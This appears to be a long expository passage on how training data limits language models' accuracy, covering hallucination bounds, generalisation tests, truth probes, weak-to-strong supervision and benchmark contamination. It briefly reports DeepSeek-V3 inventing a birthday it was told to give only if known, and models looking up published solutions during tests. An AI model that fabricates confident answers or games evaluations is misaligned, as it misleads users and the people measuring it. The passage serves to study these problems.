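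Suppose 20% of real birthday statements are about people missing from the training data. About 20% of the birthday statements a calibrated model writes must then give birthdays that are not in that data. Nearly all of these will be false, because the training data contains no evidence about which are true, and each person has 364 wrong dates (ignoring leap years) and only one right date.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, extended the result to models that answer questions and may say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%,

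error rate ≥ *r* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

Here *r* is the share of training examples that are sole mentions, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question, *N* is the number of training examples, and *δ* measures how badly calibrated the model is.

If 20 million of 100 million birthday statements are sole mentions, *r* is 20%. With 364 wrong dates, the second term is about 0.5 points, and the third is about 1.5 points. If the calibration error is one point, the model must be wrong at least 17% of the time. With 10,000 statements in the same proportions, the third term alone would be about 90 points, so the calculation would prove nothing.

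Kalai and colleagues also prove that some calibrated models can do nearly this well. In the example with 100 million statements, such a model could keep its error rate to about 20.1%, so no general argument could show that errors must be much more common than sole mentions.

The result rests on strong assumptions:

- **The facts are arbitrary.** Each answer is random and unrelated to the others, so knowing a million birthdays does not help with the next.
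- **The training data is true**, and there is one way to write each fact.
- **Questions arrive in the same proportions as in training.** If users ask about obscure people more often than writers mention them, the error rate is likely to be higher.
- **The model is well calibrated.** This is plausible for base models, but post-training can change it.

Post-training could also, in principle, teach a language model to avoid errors by saying "I don't know." A program with a list of known answers and a calculator, for example, would never be wrong if it said this to every other question. But Kalai and colleagues found that nine of the ten popular tests they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance, so a developer who wants a high score has reason to produce a model that guesses. In May 2025 they asked DeepSeek-V3, a leading open model of the time, for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer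 only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, keep most of the original assumptions but look at how much probability a model assigns to statements outside its training data. If it assigns them any significant amount, some will almost certainly be false, whether or not the model is calibrated. Das and Srivastava also show that more data alone cannot remove these errors while the model keeps producing new statements. One version of Kalai and Vempala's bound had left open whether enough data could, because the bound became useless as the training data grew.

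The evidence that real models behave as the theory predicts is weaker. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) cites simulations by Miao and Kearns in which errors rose with the share of facts mentioned only once, as predicted. Simulations can satisfy the theory's assumptions exactly, while the web contains duplicates, mistakes and facts that depend on each other.

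### Why derivable facts escape the bound

The proof assumes that all unseen statements look equally plausible. This is roughly true of birthdays but not of arithmetic. Nobody may ever have written that 17 is less than 252,395, yet a model that has learned how numbers are ordered can tell that it is true. Kalai and Vempala exclude such *systematic* facts and say there is no statistical reason for a model to get them wrong. A model may still get them wrong because it has learned the rule badly, but the number of claims mentioned only once doesn't predict how often this happens.

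Many facts are partly predictable. Kalai and Vempala use the example of what people had for lunch, which is arbitrary for most people but predictable for someone who eats the same sandwich every day. A model that learns this habit will make fewer mistakes about what that person ate on days that no document describes.

The engineer's alloy is more like the sandwich example than the birthday example, because its resistance to seawater depends on its composition, and published results on similar alloys contain evidence about that relation. She therefore can't conclude from the bound that the model's answer is probably wrong. The answer could still be wrong, because the model may have learned the relation poorly, or this alloy may be an exception to it.

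The bound also doesn't cover facts that appear several times. Kalai and Vempala give the example of references to books and articles. Models are notorious for inventing these, although few should be missing from the training data, since even a paper that nobody cites usually appears on its authors' web pages and in several indexes.

Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, some with millions of publications and some with fewer than 50. They used software to check the titles, authors and other details. The quality of the references rose with the size of the model and the number of publications on the topic, which together explained 60% of the variation in quality across 16 models of known size. On a scale from zero to one, a tenfold increase in publications went with a gain of about 0.08. Within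 Meta's Llama family, a tenfold increase in weights went with a gain of about 0.22.

To explain this, Smith and colleagues suppose that a model stores more facts than it can keep separate, so they overlap and interfere. Repetition strengthens a fact's signal, and a larger model has less interference. A fact can be recalled when its signal is stronger than the interference. This implies an S-shaped curve, in which extra documents help most when a model gets about half the details right, and very little when it gets almost all or almost none right. The results fit this account but do not rule out others. The scores also cover only references that the models listed, presumably the ones they could recall best, so a typical reference on each topic may be harder to recall than the scores suggest.

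A model can forget a fact even when its training text repeats it often. *LMEnt* (2025) tested a model with one billion weights at intervals during its training. Between consecutive tests, the model learned about 8% of the facts that the intervening text mentioned one to ten times, and forgot about 5% of those mentioned more than a thousand times. Document counts predict average accuracy across many facts much better than they predict whether a model knows any particular one.

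### When the popular answer is wrong

More documents don't always mean more evidence for the right answer, because training rewards a model for predicting text whether or not the text is true. If thousands of pages say that people use only 10% of their brains, a model can learn to repeat the claim. Kalai and colleagues note that models reproduce errors from their training data, and that post-training reduces some common misconceptions and conspiracy theories. Their proof assumes that the training data is true, so these errors are in addition to the ones it predicts.

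The closest evidence from current models concerns facts on which sources disagree. For *Blind Men and the Elephant*, Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026) searched web documents that a standard quality filter would discard, and found 1,094 questions with at least two incompatible answers. For instance, one website gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as 26 August 1910, and another gives 27 August. Each answer also had support from an independent source that the researchers considered authoritative. They tested 32 models without search, and counted a response as complete only if it gave every verified answer.

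The best model, Kimi K3, gave complete responses to 52.4% of the questions. It gave only some of the verified answers to another 45.3% and failed on 2.4%. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did almost as well. These models had nearly always learned something about the fact, but often gave only one side of the disagreement.

Pan and colleagues then counted how many documents in an open web collection supported each side. Models gave only one answer more often when the counts were more lopsided. With a one-standard-deviation increase in documents for the more common answer, partial responses were 14 points more common and failures 10 points less common. With the same increase for the less common answer, complete responses were 15 points more common. The counts only approximate each model's training data, and the relation may not be causal.

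The researchers did not decide which answer was true. But if models favour the more common answer when both have respectable support, they probably also favour it in some cases where it is false. More writing about such a claim would make the model less accurate. This is an exception to the third premise, which holds only on average.

Asking a different model may not reveal the error. On 206 of the 1,094 questions, none of the 32 models gave all the verified answers, as one would expect if their training data overlapped as heavily as the collections that Kandpal and colleagues compared. Reasoning helped some models a good deal, raising GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of complete responses by 14 points, but it slightly lowered the rate for two of the smallest models. In some responses, reasoning led a model to treat one answer as the consensus and leave out the other.

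A model is most likely to hold a false belief after training if many pages repeat it and few correct it. The myth about the brain has been corrected many times, and so have most of the falsehoods in published fact-checks, because fact-checkers choose claims that interest the public. A user who tests a model on those falsehoods is testing it on claims that had many published corrections to learn from. A mistaken rule of thumb about corrosion, copied from one supplier's brochure to the next, may have no published correction at all. If the engineer looked up the model's answer, she would find the same mistake in the brochures.

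## Recalling an answer, working it out and recognising it as true

When a model gives the engineer the right melting point for copper, she learns little about how it would handle a question that no document answers. That depends on how the model arrived at the figure, which it could have done in at least four ways.

In the simplest kind of recall, a model repeats a sentence from its training data, such as a handbook entry, word for word. It can also recall a fact in new words, for instance by using the melting point in that entry to answer a child's question about melting coins.

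Some questions have no single source, and a model can answer them by aggregating, which means combining what different people wrote. If the engineer asks how long brass fittings last on a boat, the relevant text comes from boat owners, suppliers and metallurgists, who each know part of the answer and sometimes disagree.

Derivation means working out an answer from other facts. Suppose the engineer gives the lengths of a copper bar and a steel bar at room temperature, and asks which will be longer at 200 °C. Probably nobody has written down the answer, but a model can calculate it using the two metals' expansion rates.

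Both kinds of recall need a document that states the fact. Aggregation needs documents about the question or similar ones. Derivation needs only the starting facts and a method, so it can go furthest beyond the training data. A model may mix these methods, for example by recalling the expansion rates and deriving the rest. We can rarely tell from a right answer which methods produced it.

### Answers as a vote among documents

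Around the time of GPT-4 and Claude 3, the AI researcher Owain Evans argued that when a model answers immediately, it has usually not weighed the evidence. A model confirms Fermat's Last Theorem because mathematicians have written that it is true, not because it has checked the proof. Most people who can state the theorem have not checked the proof either. If asked to justify its answer, the model may give good reasons, but those reasons did not cause the answer.

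Evans thinks the model still does more than repeat what people wrote, because it combines many human answers. It gives more weight to text that is relevant to the question and to text resembling the sources that led to truthful answers in post-training. He compares this to averaging many people's forecasts, which is often more accurate than most of the individual forecasters.

Aggregating answers from many pages can be much more accurate than relying on one page, but it can also fail. If 101 pages answer a yes-or-no question, each with a 60% chance of being right and with independent errors, the majority will be right about 98% of the time. If all the pages copied one brochure that had a 60% chance of being right, the majority would be right only 60% of the time. If the pages were independent but each had only a 40% chance of being right, the majority would be right about 2% of the time.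 Evans likewise expects aggregation to fail when nearly all the human answers in a field are poor.

He also describes a cruder picture, which he credits to Andrew Trask, in which every training document votes on the answer and documents that resemble the question count for more. Documents about similar alloys would then decide the model's answer about the engineer's new alloy. If the new alloy corrodes in an unusual way, their votes will all be wrong.

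Evans calls the voting picture inaccurate, because models can solve new problems in elementary mathematics without writing out any reasoning. He presents his broader account as partly speculative, and names three ways in which a model might evaluate evidence silently:

- It might judge by intuition, as experts sometimes do. But even the best experts lack reliable instant intuitions in some fields, which is why people rely on proofs and experiments.
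- It might reason a little internally. To say whether President Eisenhower was born before George Orwell, a model can compare two birth years that it learned separately. GPT-4 struggled with such questions when the years were close.
- It might have worked out the answer during training, while storing related facts compactly. He thinks this unlikely for complex scientific questions, since models trained on "A is B" do not automatically infer "B is A".

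### When a model reasons before it answers

Leading models now often write pages of reasoning before they answer, and Evans's account of immediate answers does not cover this. He expected written reasoning to be much more likely to cause the answer given after it, though models sometimes give an answer that doesn't follow from their reasoning. He also noted that reasoning brought only modest gains on many tasks, which was a fair description of models at the time.

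However, Calderon and colleagues found that long reasoning helped models mainly with facts they had already stored, so some of what looks like working out an answer is a search of memory.

A model that answers immediately may not be recalling the answer. Developers can use a technique called distillation, which trains a model on conclusions that it or another model reached by long reasoning, so that it later gives similar conclusions at once. Evans expected distillation to improve models' quick judgements of new claims, much as years of slow practice give a human expert good intuitions.

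His point about where the starting facts come from still holds. If the published corrosion rates are wrong for the alloy, a model can reason carefully for an hour and will probably carry the error through to its conclusion. An expert can instead put a sample in seawater and measure the corrosion rate.

### Chess positions that nobody has written about

One way to measure how much models depend on familiar material is to keep the task the same and make the material less familiar. Chess suits this because players have analysed the common openings in many books and forums, but there are around 10⁴³ possible positions, so a few odd moves usually produce one that nobody has discussed.

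In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) built three sets of 500 positions. The well-known positions each occur at least 1,000 times in a database of games between masters. For the "random moves" positions, the researchers played ten random legal moves for each side and discarded any position that appeared in the database. The remaining positions still look somewhat like ordinary chess. For the "random squares" positions, they scattered the kings and up to ten other pieces per side across the board. These positions break no rule about where pieces may stand, but would almost never arise in a real game.

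Each model had to suggest the best move. A chess engine then measured how much the move damaged the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, up to 1,000. Illegal moves scored 1,000.

| Average loss per move | Well-known | Random moves | Random squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, least reasoning | 14 | 207 | 729 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, least reasoning | 35 | 434 | 830 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | about 51 | about 493 | about 846 |
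| GPT-5, moderate reasoning | 12 | about 72 | 299 |

(The approximate figures follow from the averages and percentage changes that Pleiss and colleagues report.)

Every model played much worse in stranger positions. This may be partly because strange positions are harder for any player. Leela Chess Zero, a program that learned only from games against itself, had an average loss of 4 in one set and 54 in another. When Pleiss and colleagues left out illegal moves and compared the rest with random legal ones, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did about four times better than chance in well-known positions but no better than chance when the pieces were on random squares.

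Illegal moves are stronger evidence, because the rules are the same in every position. Gemini 3 Flash suggested an illegal move in 0.2% of the well-known positions, 8.2% of those reached by random moves and 51.6% of those with pieces on random squares. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 2.2%, 17.0% and 72.0%. Someone who had seen only the results for well-known positions would reasonably have concluded that both models knew how the pieces move.

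Another possible reason for the illegal moves is that the models misread the board instead of misapplying the rules. They received each position as a line of letters and numbers, and a scattered board produces an unusual line. The researchers did not test other ways of describing the positions. They also counted badly written moves as illegal, which affected 14.4% of Claude's answers, but the overall pattern was the same when they scored the moves in a second notation.

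Reasoning improved GPT-5's play in all three sets of positions, but Pleiss and colleagues suggest that it mainly amplifies memorisation, because it helped less per token in strange positions. (A token is a piece of text, about three-quarters of a word on average.) Each thousand tokens of reasoning reduced the loss by 22.5% in well-known positions and by 3.8% in positions with pieces on random squares.

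These percentages are misleading because they divide the improvement by the amount of text GPT-5 wrote, which was about 3,400 tokens for a well-known position and about 17,000 for one with random squares. Even perfect play on the random squares would have counted as an improvement of only 5.9% per thousand tokens. Average loss is a fairer measure. Reasoning cut it from about 846 to 299 on the random squares, which GPT-5 can't have achieved by remembering the positions. It may have remembered general tactics, but it must have worked out how to apply them. It still played far worse than in the openings, where its average loss was 12.

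### The same program in a rare language

Programming allows a similar comparison. Many programming languages can express any algorithm that Python can, but people have written far more Python. For *EsoLang-Bench*, Sharma and Chopra (2026) wrote 80 problems, from adding two numbers to finding the longest rising sequence in a list. They asked five leading models to solve them in Python, JavaScript and five obscure languages. A program counted as correct only if its output was exactly right in all six tests.

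For the obscure languages, the models received the full documentation. Sharma and Chopra also tried adding three worked examples, and letting the models see their errors and try again up to five times. For each language, the table shows the best score by any model with any of these methods, and the number of public projects tagged with the language's name on GitHub, a site where programmers share code.

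| Language | Projects on GitHub | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 684,596 | 100% |
| JavaScript | 648,084 | 100% |
| Brainfuck | 2,028 | 6.2% |
| Whitespace | 125 | 0% |
| Befunge-98 | 86 | 11.2% |
| Unlambda | 25 | 1.2% |
| Shakespeare | 11 | 2.5% |

The best models solved all 80 problems in Python, so they were able to solve the problems themselves. In the obscure languages, no model solved any problem outside the easiest quarter. Examples raised scores by only 0.8 points on average. GPT-5.4 got the best result, in Befunge-98, when it could see its errors and try again.

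The kind of failure also varied by language. In Brainfuck and Befunge-98, GPT-5.4 usually wrote programs that the computer could read, but many did the wrong thing. In the other three languages, 70–100% of its programs failed before they started. For instance, some of its Whitespace programs contained visible characters, though the language uses only spaces, tabs and line breaks.

It is hard to tell how much of the gap comes from unfamiliarity, because the inventors of these languages made them difficult on purpose. Brainfuck has eight commands, which move along a strip of memory and change one cell at a time. A programmer who knew only Python would struggle with it too. Sharma and Chopra describe the exotic design as a more important source of difficulty than the lack of training data. Scores on the obscure languages also don't rise with the number of projects. Befunge-98 has fewer projects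 than Whitespace but was the easiest for the models, though the differences are only a few problems.

The models did better with a language that resembled a familiar one. Sharma and Chopra cite an earlier study of Pyth, a language derived from Python, in which examples raised a model's accuracy from 16.7% to 30.8%.

Results like these can become outdated as models improve. In chess, Pleiss and colleagues found that GPT-3.5, a model from 2023, suggested illegal moves in 75% of all positions, while GPT-5 with minimal reasoning did so in 34%. Progress was much slower on the random squares, where the average loss fell by 9% from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o and by 6% from GPT-4o to GPT-5. But letting GPT-5 reason for longer cut that loss by nearly two-thirds, so models can improve suddenly on unfamiliar tasks even after several generations of slow progress.

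### Facts that a model can repeat but not use

A model has to combine facts to work out an answer, and it may fail to do so even if it knows each fact separately. Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, tested this by teaching new facts to six small open models with one to eight billion weights. The facts came from biomedical and academic databases, and the models could answer only about 4–6% of questions about them beforehand.

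In one example, a model learned that a gene called IGFBP3 is expressed in embryos and that the drug mecasermin targets IGFBP3. The researchers then asked which drug targets the gene that is expressed in embryos. The answer, mecasermin, follows from the two facts, though the new training text didn't state this conclusion.

After training, the models recalled 97–100% of the individual facts but got only 5–18% of the chained questions right when they had to answer immediately. The researchers also taught facts in separate training runs and adjusted all of a model's weights, a more thorough method, but accuracy on the chained questions never exceeded 61%.

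Writing out the reasoning helped somewhat. For the Qwen model with seven billion weights, it raised accuracy on chained biomedical questions from 12% to 39%, probably because once the model has written "IGFBP3", it can use that name to recall the drug. But telling the model to do this reduced accuracy on questions about what two entries had in common from 77% to 40%.

Dai and colleagues traced part of the problem to where the models stored the facts. A language model processes text in a series of layers, each working on the output of the one before. Usable information about the new facts was present in early and late layers, but often did not reach the middle layers in a form that let the model connect one fact to another. When the researchers copied this information from one layer to another, accuracy on chained questions rose to 18–54%. They used the right answers to choose the layers that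 worked best, so the result shows that the information was there but not that a user could get at it.

These models are tiny by current standards, and they learned the facts from repeated questions during brief extra training. Facts that appear in many contexts during pre-training may well be easier to use. Still, the results are a reason not to infer too much from checked facts. The engineer might confirm that a model correctly states the composition of her alloy and how each ingredient behaves in seawater, and still not know whether it can combine these facts.

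### Do internal signals track truth or familiarity?

If a model's internal activity differed between true and false statements, even for claims nobody had documented, the engineer could get some evidence about her alloy by looking inside the model. Researchers have looked for such a difference using *probes*, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal activity to detect a property such as whether a statement is true.

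Probes work well on simple documented facts. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested statements about subjects such as cities and animals. They trained two kinds of probe on a Llama model with eight billion weights, and also measured how likely the model was to call each statement true. All three methods achieved an AUC of at least 0.96. AUC is the chance that a method will score a randomly chosen true statement above a randomly chosen false one, so random guessing would give 0.5.

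But the probes may have been detecting familiarity rather than truth. People write that Surat is in India far more often than they write that it is in Peru, so a probe that detected only familiarity would also do well on this test.

Haller and colleagues altered the statements to test whether the signal depended on familiar wording. They added typing errors and stray punctuation, reordered the words to sound like Yoda from *Star Wars*, and translated the statements into French and Spanish. They measured *perplexity*, which is how unexpected a text is to a model, and treated higher perplexity as a sign that similar text was rarer in training. For one family of models with public training data, they confirmed that perplexity was closely related to how often the phrases appeared in that data.

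The AUC fell as perplexity rose. This happened with all three methods, on all four sets of statements and in most of the models, though one small Gemma model was barely affected. It also happened for facts the model usually got right. The researchers trained new probes for each altered set, so the decline was not just due to old probes working poorly on new wording.

The decline fits the idea that the signal depends on familiarity, but other results by Haller and colleagues fit it less well:

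- Translation did more harm than its perplexity would suggest. The translated statements were no more unexpected to the model than the originals, but the AUC fell sharply.
- Subjects that seemed better covered in training were not more robust. The signal held up well for electrical engineering, where the original questions had relatively high perplexity, and fell steeply for American history, where they had low perplexity.

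The second result matters here because it concerns the statements' subjects as well as their wording. If familiarity with a subject made the signal more robust, American history should have been among the most robust subjects. However, Haller and colleagues judged coverage by the perplexity of the questions rather than by counting documents on each subject. They also noticed that subjects with longer sentences, such as world history, were sometimes less robust. So the finding is evidence, though not strong evidence, against a simple link between coverage and robustness.

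### Truth signals that carry over to new subjects

If probes detected only familiar wording, a probe trained on one subject should do badly on another. The evidence is mixed. Haller and colleagues describe a 2023 argument by Marks and Tegmark that models represent truth consistently across tasks, so a probe trained on one set of statements should work on others. Later studies found that probes carried over between tasks that needed similar skills or reasoning, but several others found that they often failed on new datasets and especially on new domains.

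Some failures may come from the probe rather than the model. In an earlier study, probes trained on ordinary statements did not work on negated ones, such as "Surat is not in India". When Haller and colleagues trained a new probe on negated statements, it worked about as well as on the originals. The model's activity therefore still differed between true and false negated statements, but the old probe had learned a pattern that did not apply to them.

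If a probe trained on statements about cities also works on statements about medicines, it is detecting something more general than facts about cities, which is evidence for a truth signal. But if the facts about medicines are also well documented, the probe could be detecting that true statements resemble what the model has read. To separate truth from familiarity, researchers need true statements that are unfamiliar to the model or false ones that are familiar.

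Popular misconceptions are one such case, because they are familiar but false. One of the four question sets in the study by Haller and colleagues is designed to tempt models into repeating them, and the probe did well above chance on the unaltered version. A probe that only detected how often a claim is repeated would probably have done worse. However, many of these misconceptions have published corrections, and the models may have learned from those too.

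In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested whether 21 open models still called a real fact true when 100 invented statements came before the question. In some tests, the statements all came from well-known fiction, such as the claim that the city of Bikini Bottom is in the Pacific Ocean. In others, they all used made-up names that were almost certainly absent from the models' training data, such as a city of Norminsk in a place called Jamoates.

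Statements with unfamiliar, made-up names usually affected the models more than statements from fiction did. They caused the median model to stop accepting 51–53% of the true statements about cities that it had previously accepted, compared with 27% for statements from fiction. Dies and colleagues found that rare or obscure concepts were a theme among the abandoned facts in 15 of the 21 models.

They also ran a version with probes, and those results changed much less. When they trained the probe to count the invented statements as true, it rejected fewer than 8% of the real facts it had previously accepted. But the models did not see the invented statements before the real ones in this version, because the researchers changed only the labels used to train the probe. The two results therefore can't show that a model's internal signals still marked a fact as true when its answer changed.

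Neither experiment directly tests true and false claims whose answers the models could not have learned. Rewording tests whether a model can still recognise a fact it has learned when the fact appears in an unusual form, but the fact is as well documented as before. The engineer's claim that "this alloy will not crack after thirty years in seawater" is an ordinary sentence with low perplexity, but the model lacks evidence about whether it is true. A probe could therefore cope with any number of typing errors and still fail on the alloy claim, or fail on the typing errors and still succeed on the alloy claim if the model can derive the answer from what it has learned.

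### Supervision on tasks that were not new

The same problem affects research on how people could supervise models whose work they can't check. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI imitated this situation by training a strong model on a weak model's labels, many of which were wrong. They wanted to know whether the strong model would copy the mistakes or do better than the weak model.

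They measured how much of the possible improvement the strong model achieved:

share recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's accuracy after training on correct labels. If the supervisor gets 60%, the student gets 70% and the ceiling is 80%, the student has recovered half the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. On a range of language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half the gap when supervised by a GPT-2-level model, and nearly 80% of it when the researchers also encouraged it to be confident in its own predictions.

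Burns and colleagues warned that these results, though they seem encouraging for anyone who can check only easy claims, might be too optimistic, because GPT-4's pre-training data probably included many of the tasks, at least indirectly. One task used simple science questions, and the training data very likely contained similar ones. The weak labels may then have done little more than get GPT-4 to recall answers that people had already written. They called this problem pretraining leakage, and pointed out that there may be no such text to draw on when a model's abilities exceed those of people.

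Burns and colleagues used images to check whether the effect could occur without leakage. The supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier that labelled 56.6% of the test photographs correctly. The students were built on DINO, a family of models that had learned from images without category labels. Burns and colleagues had AlexNet label 40,000 photographs, used those labels to train simple classifiers on top of the DINO models, and tested the classifiers on another 10,000 photographs.

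With the larger DINO model, the student classified 64.2% of the photographs correctly, against a ceiling of 74.9%. It scored 7.6 points higher than its supervisor, which closed about 42% of the 18.3-point gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. With the smaller model, the student closed about 58% of a narrower gap. So a student can do better than its supervisor even when its pre-training included none of the answers.

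The check removes the answers but leaves the subject matter familiar. DINO had learned from very large numbers of photographs, and sorting another photograph of a dog differs from judging an alloy that nobody has tested. The check also concerns image classification, so it does not show how much leakage contributed to the results in language. Measuring that would require language tasks whose answers did not exist when the model was trained, such as predicting the results of unpublished experiments.

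Another of their experiments is closer to the engineer's position. Burns and colleagues trained models on correct solutions to only easy chess puzzles, rather than on faulty labels, and then tested them on hard ones. The models improved on puzzles somewhat harder than those they trained on, but on the hardest puzzles they did no better than before, and sometimes slightly worse. On the language tasks, large models trained only on easy examples often did well across the full range of difficulty, but these are the tasks the models may have seen before.

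## When the test or its answers were in the training data

Burns and colleagues suspected that GPT-4's training data included many of their language tasks, but they did not measure how much this raised its scores. Other researchers have estimated such effects by deliberately adding test questions to training data or by comparing scores on old and new test questions.

### How a test can give away its answers

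Suppose the engineer turns her 100 statements into a quiz and publishes it with an answer key. A later model could do well on her quiz, or on another test, for several bad reasons.

| Source of the advantage | Example | Would deleting exact copies of the test remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| The exact question and answer | A student posts the engineer's quiz and answer key on a forum. | Yes |
| A paraphrase or translation | A teacher rewrites the quiz in Spanish. | No |
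| Evidence leakage | A test asks for a forecast, as of June 2023, of whether a country will enter a recession that year. The model's training data includes articles from 2024 about the winter's layoffs. | No |
| Training on many similar tasks | A developer trains a model on thousands of word problems that closely resemble those in a school mathematics test. | No |
| A search tool | During a programming test, a model finds the published solution online. | No |

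Finding an answer with a search tool during a test inflates scores in the same way as contamination, though it isn't contamination in the strict sense because the search doesn't change the training data.

Training on similar tasks is harder to judge. A model that has practised thousands of word problems may really have become better at them. Its score is then a fair guide for people who want a model to solve word problems, but it misleads those who take it as a sign of general mathematical ability.

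Whether a text counts as evidence leakage depends on the purpose of the test. A model can learn copper's melting point from a handbook without spoiling a test of recall, but an article from 2024 spoils a test of forecasting from June 2023, because no forecaster could have read it then. Zhang and Stadie point out that this kind of leakage can occur without a copy of the question, since later events produce both the outcome and the articles about it.

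### Why published tests end up in training data

Developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where people who build tests usually publish them. Many tests also start from public material. SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems that OpenAI released in August 2024, takes its problems from 12 open-source Python projects. Many developers train models on those projects, so the solutions were available to them before the test existed.

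Once a test is popular, people discuss it, print examples in papers and post their own solutions. Even OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), an article about this problem, prints the official fixes for several tasks. Questions with reliable answers probably spread more than others, because teachers and developers want exercises they can mark. Newer models also tend to have later training cutoffs, so a test published too late to be in one model's training data may be in its successor's.

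Test builders can slow this down. OpenAI recommends password-protecting the files and adding canary strings, unusual sequences of characters that developers can search for to exclude a file from training. But someone who copies a single question into a blog post probably won't include the string.

### What a known number of copies adds

It is hard to measure how much a leaked test question helps a model trained on the real web, because the questions that people copy most may also be the easiest. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem by training pairs of models from scratch. Both models in a pair had the same design and trained on the same web pages, but one also trained on book passages, biographies and test questions with their answers. The researchers randomly assigned each question to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. In the longer training runs, of 500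 billion tokens, the additions made up only 0.016% of the text.

Zhang and Stadie later used the published results for the largest pair of models, with eight billion weights, to estimate how much contamination raised accuracy on four multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense. The contaminated model was 18.6 points more accurate than the clean one on questions with 16 copies in its training data. It was 2.2 points less accurate on questions with no copies, which reflects other differences between the two training runs. Adding the 2.2 points to correct for those differences gives a gain of about 21 points.

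| Copies of each question | Average gain in accuracy, in points |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 7 to 8 |
| 16 | 21 |
| 64 | 38 |
| 256 | 40 |

The gain from one copy is small enough to be due to chance. Gains level off after 64 copies, presumably because the model then gets nearly all the copied questions right. If 30% of a test's questions had 16 copies each and the rest had none, the overall score would rise by about six points (30% of the 21-point gain from 16 copies).

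Wei and colleagues found that the inserted copies led to almost no improvement on other questions from the same tests, apart from small gains on one test and in some versions of another. On WinoGrande, a test of common sense, the contaminated models did worse. Its questions come in pairs of nearly identical sentences with opposite answers, such as "The trophy does not fit in the case because it is too big" and the same sentence with "small", and the model must decide what "it" refers to. The researchers inserted only one sentence from each pair. The contaminated models did worse on the other sentence than on sentences from pairs they had never seen, as if they had learned the answer but not the reason for it.

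These gains do not transfer directly to commercial models, because several conditions affect the value of a copy:

- **The amount of other text.** The same number of copies had less effect in a larger collection. When Wei and colleagues trained models on only 100 billion tokens, even one copy raised accuracy on three of the tests. Meta trained its Llama 3 models on about 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as the largest Hubble run, which would dilute each copy further.
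- **The size of the model.** The models with eight billion weights memorised more from a given number of copies than those with one billion. Leading models are probably far larger, which works against dilution.
- **The timing.** When the researchers inserted copies only during the first quarter of training, the finished model had forgotten them. Copies in the last quarter had more effect than copies spread throughout.

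A developer who knew that a question appeared 16 times in a model's training data could therefore expect the model's score to be somewhat inflated, but could not correct it by simply subtracting 21 points.

### Why deleting exact copies is not enough

Developers often screen training data for long runs of words that also appear in a test. Wei and colleagues did this to keep their counts of copies accurate, and removed 7,540 documents. They also checked the test questions for duplicates but missed one set.

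That set, called ELLie, tests whether a model can supply words that a sentence leaves out, as in "Ann ordered tea and Ben coffee". The clean models scored close to zero. The contaminated models got more than half of the questions right, including questions with no copies in their training data. Many ELLie questions share a first sentence and differ only in the second, so held-out questions often closely resembled questions in the training data. The duplicate check missed this because no two questions were identical. Wei and colleagues concluded that they could not use ELLie to study how larger collections dilute contamination.

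A search for exact wording also misses paraphrases, but their effect on scores varies. Wei and colleagues trained further models on reworded questions from MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and these models did no better than random guessing on the original questions. Reworded biographies had a much larger effect. Given only a person's name, the larger model was better at picking out facts about that person after training on many different paraphrases than after training on the same number of exact copies.

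A possible reason is that a model can use the facts in a biography in many forms, whereas an exam question also requires it to pick the right option in a particular format. The models were also weak at MMLU to begin with. A leading model that had read a paraphrased question and its answer would probably be better at recognising the original, so the MMLU result offers little reassurance to anyone testing such a model.

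Screening for evidence leakage is even harder, because a developer would have to remove every article that bears on the answer. For many tests, this would mean removing all text about the subject. Methods that look for signs of exposure in a model's behaviour avoid some of these difficulties but have others.

### Old tests and new ones

A model that does well on an old test because it memorised the questions should do worse on new questions of the same kind. The best-known comparison used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that OpenAI released in 2021. In 2024, Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, had people write about a thousand new problems to match the style and difficulty of the old ones. Some models scored up to about 8 points lower on this new set, GSM1k, while most of the leading models of the time showed little or no drop.

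Once a newly written twin of a test is published, later models may train on it, so later projects keep adding questions. LiveCodeBench collects problems from programming contests and records when each was released, which lets testers compare a model's results on problems from before and after its training cutoff. That comparison would be unfair if contests had become harder, so Zhang and Stadie measured each model's results relative to those of models with cutoffs in 2025, after the dates they were examining. Those later models could have been trained on problems from both sides of each date.

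GPT-4o's relative advantage was 9.0 points larger on problems from the 160 days before its cutoff than on problems from the 160 days after. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the difference was 9.5 points. Neither model showed a significant jump at other dates the researchers tried, such as other models' cutoffs. This suggests that the difference came from exposure rather than a general change in the contests.

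Both models were among the best of 2024, so the small drops on GSM1k do not show that leading models of that period were unaffected by having test material in their training data. Contest problems are much harder than school arithmetic, so memorization could raise scores on them more.

The evidence is weaker for more recent models. Zhang and Stadie looked for similar jumps on forecasting questions in four of them and found a significant one only for GPT-5.5, and only in one of two versions of the analysis. They warn that their tests could have missed smaller effects.

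Comparing a model's scores on an old test and a new one does not show whether contamination raised the old score unless the tests are otherwise similar. OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set of programming problems, as a replacement for SWE-bench Verified. But the new problems are not matched in difficulty to the old ones, and OpenAI later estimated that about 30% of the new ones were broken. A lower score on the new set could come from harder problems, faulty tests or less contamination.

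### Two separate faults in SWE-bench Verified

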